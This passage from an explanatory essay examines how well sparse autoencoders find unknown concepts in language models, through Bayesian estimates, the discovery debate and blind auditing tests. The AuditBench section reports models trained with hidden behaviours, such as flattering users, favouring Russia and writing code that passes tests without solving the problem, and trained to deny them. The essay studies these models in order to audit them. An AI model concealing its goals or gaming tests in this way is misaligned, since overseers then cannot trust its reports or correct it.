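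$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%.$$

If the chance of revealing it were 30%, the result would be 7.2%. An auditor with other evidence might find this reduction useful, but it is a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

### What a silent latent shows

The same difficulty arises when the dictionary does have a latent for the concept. The example latent for "starts with S" in the opening section had a recall of 0.70 and fired wrongly on 10 of 900 other words. When it fires, the odds that the word starts with S go up by a factor of

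$$\frac{0.70}{10/900} = 63.$$

When it doesn't fire, the odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{0.30}{890/900} \approx 0.30,$$

so they fall only to about a third. A firing is strong evidence that the concept is present, and silence is weak evidence that it is absent.

Absorption makes a latent's misses systematic. If they were random, five failures to activate in a row would multiply the odds that the concept is present by about 0.003. But the Gemma latent for "starts with S" that missed "short" would presumably miss it again in similar contexts, so after the first failure, a fifth is almost no further evidence that the concept is absent. If a general latent for dangerous requests missed one topic in the same way, someone could send a hundred requests on that topic without activating it.

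Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent. A researcher can check for a known concept by training a probe on labelled examples, but can't do this for a concept that nobody has identified.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are worth using for discovery despite their poor record on known concepts. They divide the published results by whether the concept is an input to the task or an output. In classifying text, steering a model or removing knowledge from it, the researcher specifies a concept and then acts on it. These tasks have produced most of the negative results, and other methods exist for all of them. In discovery, the concept is what the researcher hopes to find, so a probe is no help because it needs the concept specified in advance.

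One of their main examples comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for what makes people click on news headlines. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as how many people engaged with a headline.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis to test.

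This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

The other main example is Anthropic's work on how a language model completes a rhyme. The model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then one ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and they confirmed this by intervening on the model. They used transcoders, a close relative of sparse autoencoders that predicts a component's output from its input, so the result is only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders.

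Peng and colleagues also answer the objection that latents are unreliable. Every headline a latent misses is an error if the latent is used as a classifier, but a latent that misses some headlines can still suggest a concept as a hypothesis. Researchers can then label the headlines directly, without the latent, and test whether the concept predicts engagement.

A rough calculation supports this answer for latents with modest holes, but not for concepts that are badly split. Suppose a rare concept affects engagement, and a latent fires on a random share $r$ of the headlines that contain it and on no others. The strength of the statistical evidence, measured in standard errors, then shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{r}$:

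| How the dictionary represents the concept | $r$ for each latent | Evidence in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| One perfect latent | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| One latent with holes | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Ten narrow latents | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| No latent | – | None |

The researcher would still find the concept at a recall of 0.7. But if the dictionary splits it evenly among ten latents, each has a score of 1.9, which about 57 in 1,000 irrelevant latents would reach by chance. The researcher would probably discard all ten. Later checks can't correct this because they apply only to concepts that someone has already selected.

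The answer therefore deals with false discoveries, but Peng and colleagues don't estimate how many relevant concepts their examples failed to find. Their division of the evidence into acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones also doesn't fit the coverage tests very well. Looking for boroughs in a dictionary checks whether it lists the concepts a model represents, and discovery depends on that list. Unlike classification and steering, this search doesn't act on a known concept.

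Gaps in the list don't defeat their position, though, because it requires only that sparse autoencoders find useful things that other methods would miss. Movva and colleagues' comparison supports this, and so does a further experiment by Beattie and colleagues with butterflies. Two species of *Heliconius* have evolved to look almost identical in many places, but biologists know of small differences between them. The researchers ranked latents by

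$$|2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|,$$

where the AUROC measures how well a latent's strongest response in a photograph separates the two species. The ranking needed labels for the species but not for any part of the wing.

The researchers tried three pairs of look-alikes, and for each pair the top latent matched a known difference, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Of the five highest-ranked latents for each pair, between 60% and 100% matched known differences. This is a good result for discovery, because a biologist who examined those five latents would have found at least three real differences. But these percentages measure precision, so a difference with no latent would not lower them. The researchers present the work as preparation for discovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

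The version of the position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a slightly different emphasis. Peng and colleagues dropped "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title. In both abstracts, they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but in the newer one they describe them as "especially powerful" for discovery rather than just "powerful".

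### Three hopes and what remains of them

In the exchange with Marks about harmful intent, Nanda said researchers initially hoped sparse autoencoders would find "unknown unknowns" (things nobody had thought to look for), represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose activations completely. His team had aimed its test at the last two hopes. He still considered discovery promising, but called it a weaker claim on its own.

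Tom McGrath, whose comment began the exchange, put more weight on discovery. He was enthusiastic about these methods because he thought unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something really new. Nanda agreed that most of the interesting applications involved generating hypotheses, but wasn't sure this should be the field's central focus.

Another participant, apparently a member of the Google DeepMind team, compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms. Clustering can give a quick first impression of a dataset, but the groups may have odd boundaries or leave things out, and a person has to correct them. Once researchers have a definite hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably do better. On this view, the missing boroughs are unsurprising, since nobody expects clustering to find every group a person would recognize. The commenter also questioned whether dictionaries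 lead to better hypotheses than simply talking to the model, which doesn't require expensive training beforehand.

Marks accepted the comparison with clustering and said he had always treated sparse autoencoders this way. But he thought many others had seen them as a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan of listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. This plan needs a complete and accurate dictionary, and Marks thought it reasonable for its supporters to be disappointed. In the example with five hidden concepts, they need to find all five, which has an 8% chance, rather than at least one, which has a 99% chance.

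This plan also faces a deeper problem, because there may be no complete list of concepts to find. Lewis Smith, a lead author of Google DeepMind's post on harmful intent, is among those who doubt that one exists. Smith and colleagues write that current dictionaries are far from capturing a model's true concepts, and that it is unclear whether such "true concepts" exist. For example, a chess model's knowledge of how knights move might consist only of computations that produce legal knight moves, with no direction that represents the rule. It is also unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of all the breeds.

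If a model has no true list of concepts, the share of unknown concepts that a dictionary misses isn't well defined. The argument from known to unknown concepts then has to be about a narrower set, such as the facts about a model that an auditor would want to know. This doesn't fix the plan, because a model could contain dangerous knowledge or habits that no list of directions includes. But it makes incompleteness a weaker objection for people who only want a useful tool. Smith and colleagues think a decent approximation could be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect deception.

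Marks also guessed that unknown unknowns account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and suspected that Nanda would put the figure much higher. He thought most of the value comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part that matters. His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies on gender. Someone who knows this can find and remove the latents for gender without examples that separate gender from profession.

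Missing concepts also matter for this use. If the dictionary has a general latent for female words but the latent for a name such as "Lily" has absorbed part of its direction, removing the general latent would leave some information about gender in place. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on this task, which makes the task a less demanding test than he had thought. Another commenter doubts that a lack of suitable data would be a problem in practice, since researchers could create the data with the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability.

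### Tests with planted behaviours

All of this relies on known concepts to stand in for unknown ones. A more direct test would plant concepts in a model and give it to investigators who don't know what was planted. The organizers would have the full list, so they could calculate what fraction the investigators missed. Comparing investigators who have the dictionary with those who don't would show how much the dictionary helps.

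Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests, and others express scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

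An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each version without knowing which behaviour it had. The agent could always chat with the model, and in some runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The sparse autoencoder tool ran each model on 50 fixed prompts and recorded the 50 strongest latents at every token. Another language model filtered out latents that concerned only syntax, as well as tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent received written descriptions of the remaining latents.

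With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders "provide little benefit on any target model type", so an agent with latents presumably still missed the hidden behaviour in more than half its runs. The best tools raised success to between 52% and 58% by having another language model write many varied prompts and collecting the responses, without using the target model's internals. This gives some support to the commenter's doubt that dictionaries generate better hypotheses than methods that only prompt the model.

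Latents did help in one of the two successes that the researchers describe in detail. For one version sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with latents. A gap this large would arise by chance in just under 1% of comparisons, and there were 56 models, so the gap alone is weak evidence. The record of the agent's actions makes it more convincing, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

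These results don't give a miss rate for the dictionary, because a run can fail for several reasons:

- **The agent missed the clue.** One model had learned to write programs that pass a set of tests without solving the problem. Latents for competitive programming appeared, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this behaviour.
- **The prompts didn't activate the latent.** A latent for Russian interests may have no reason to fire on a general question about the model's goals.
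- **The filter removed it.** The tool discarded latents automatically before the agent saw them.
- **The dictionary was trained too early.** It came from the original Llama model, so it could not have learned new directions that appeared when the researchers planted the behaviours.

For these reasons, the failure rate probably exaggerates how much the dictionary itself misses. But other features of the test could make it too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

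A second test used the tools without an agent. A language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each output pointed towards it. This is closer to a test of coverage, because nobody has to come up with the right hypothesis. But for sparse autoencoders, the test used latents from a single prompt that asked the model about its goal, so a concept could easily have a latent that didn't appear in the output.

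In an earlier blind test, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four human teams, three of which found the objective. People can therefore find a planted objective, but all the teams were looking for the same one, so the result is weak evidence of how many hidden objectives a dictionary would miss. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in that test. No blind test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a miss rate for the dictionaries themselves.

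Such a test would need many planted concepts to provide useful assurance. If investigators found every one of 20 independent concepts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. They would have to find about 300 without a miss to show that the rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to concepts similar to the planted ones.
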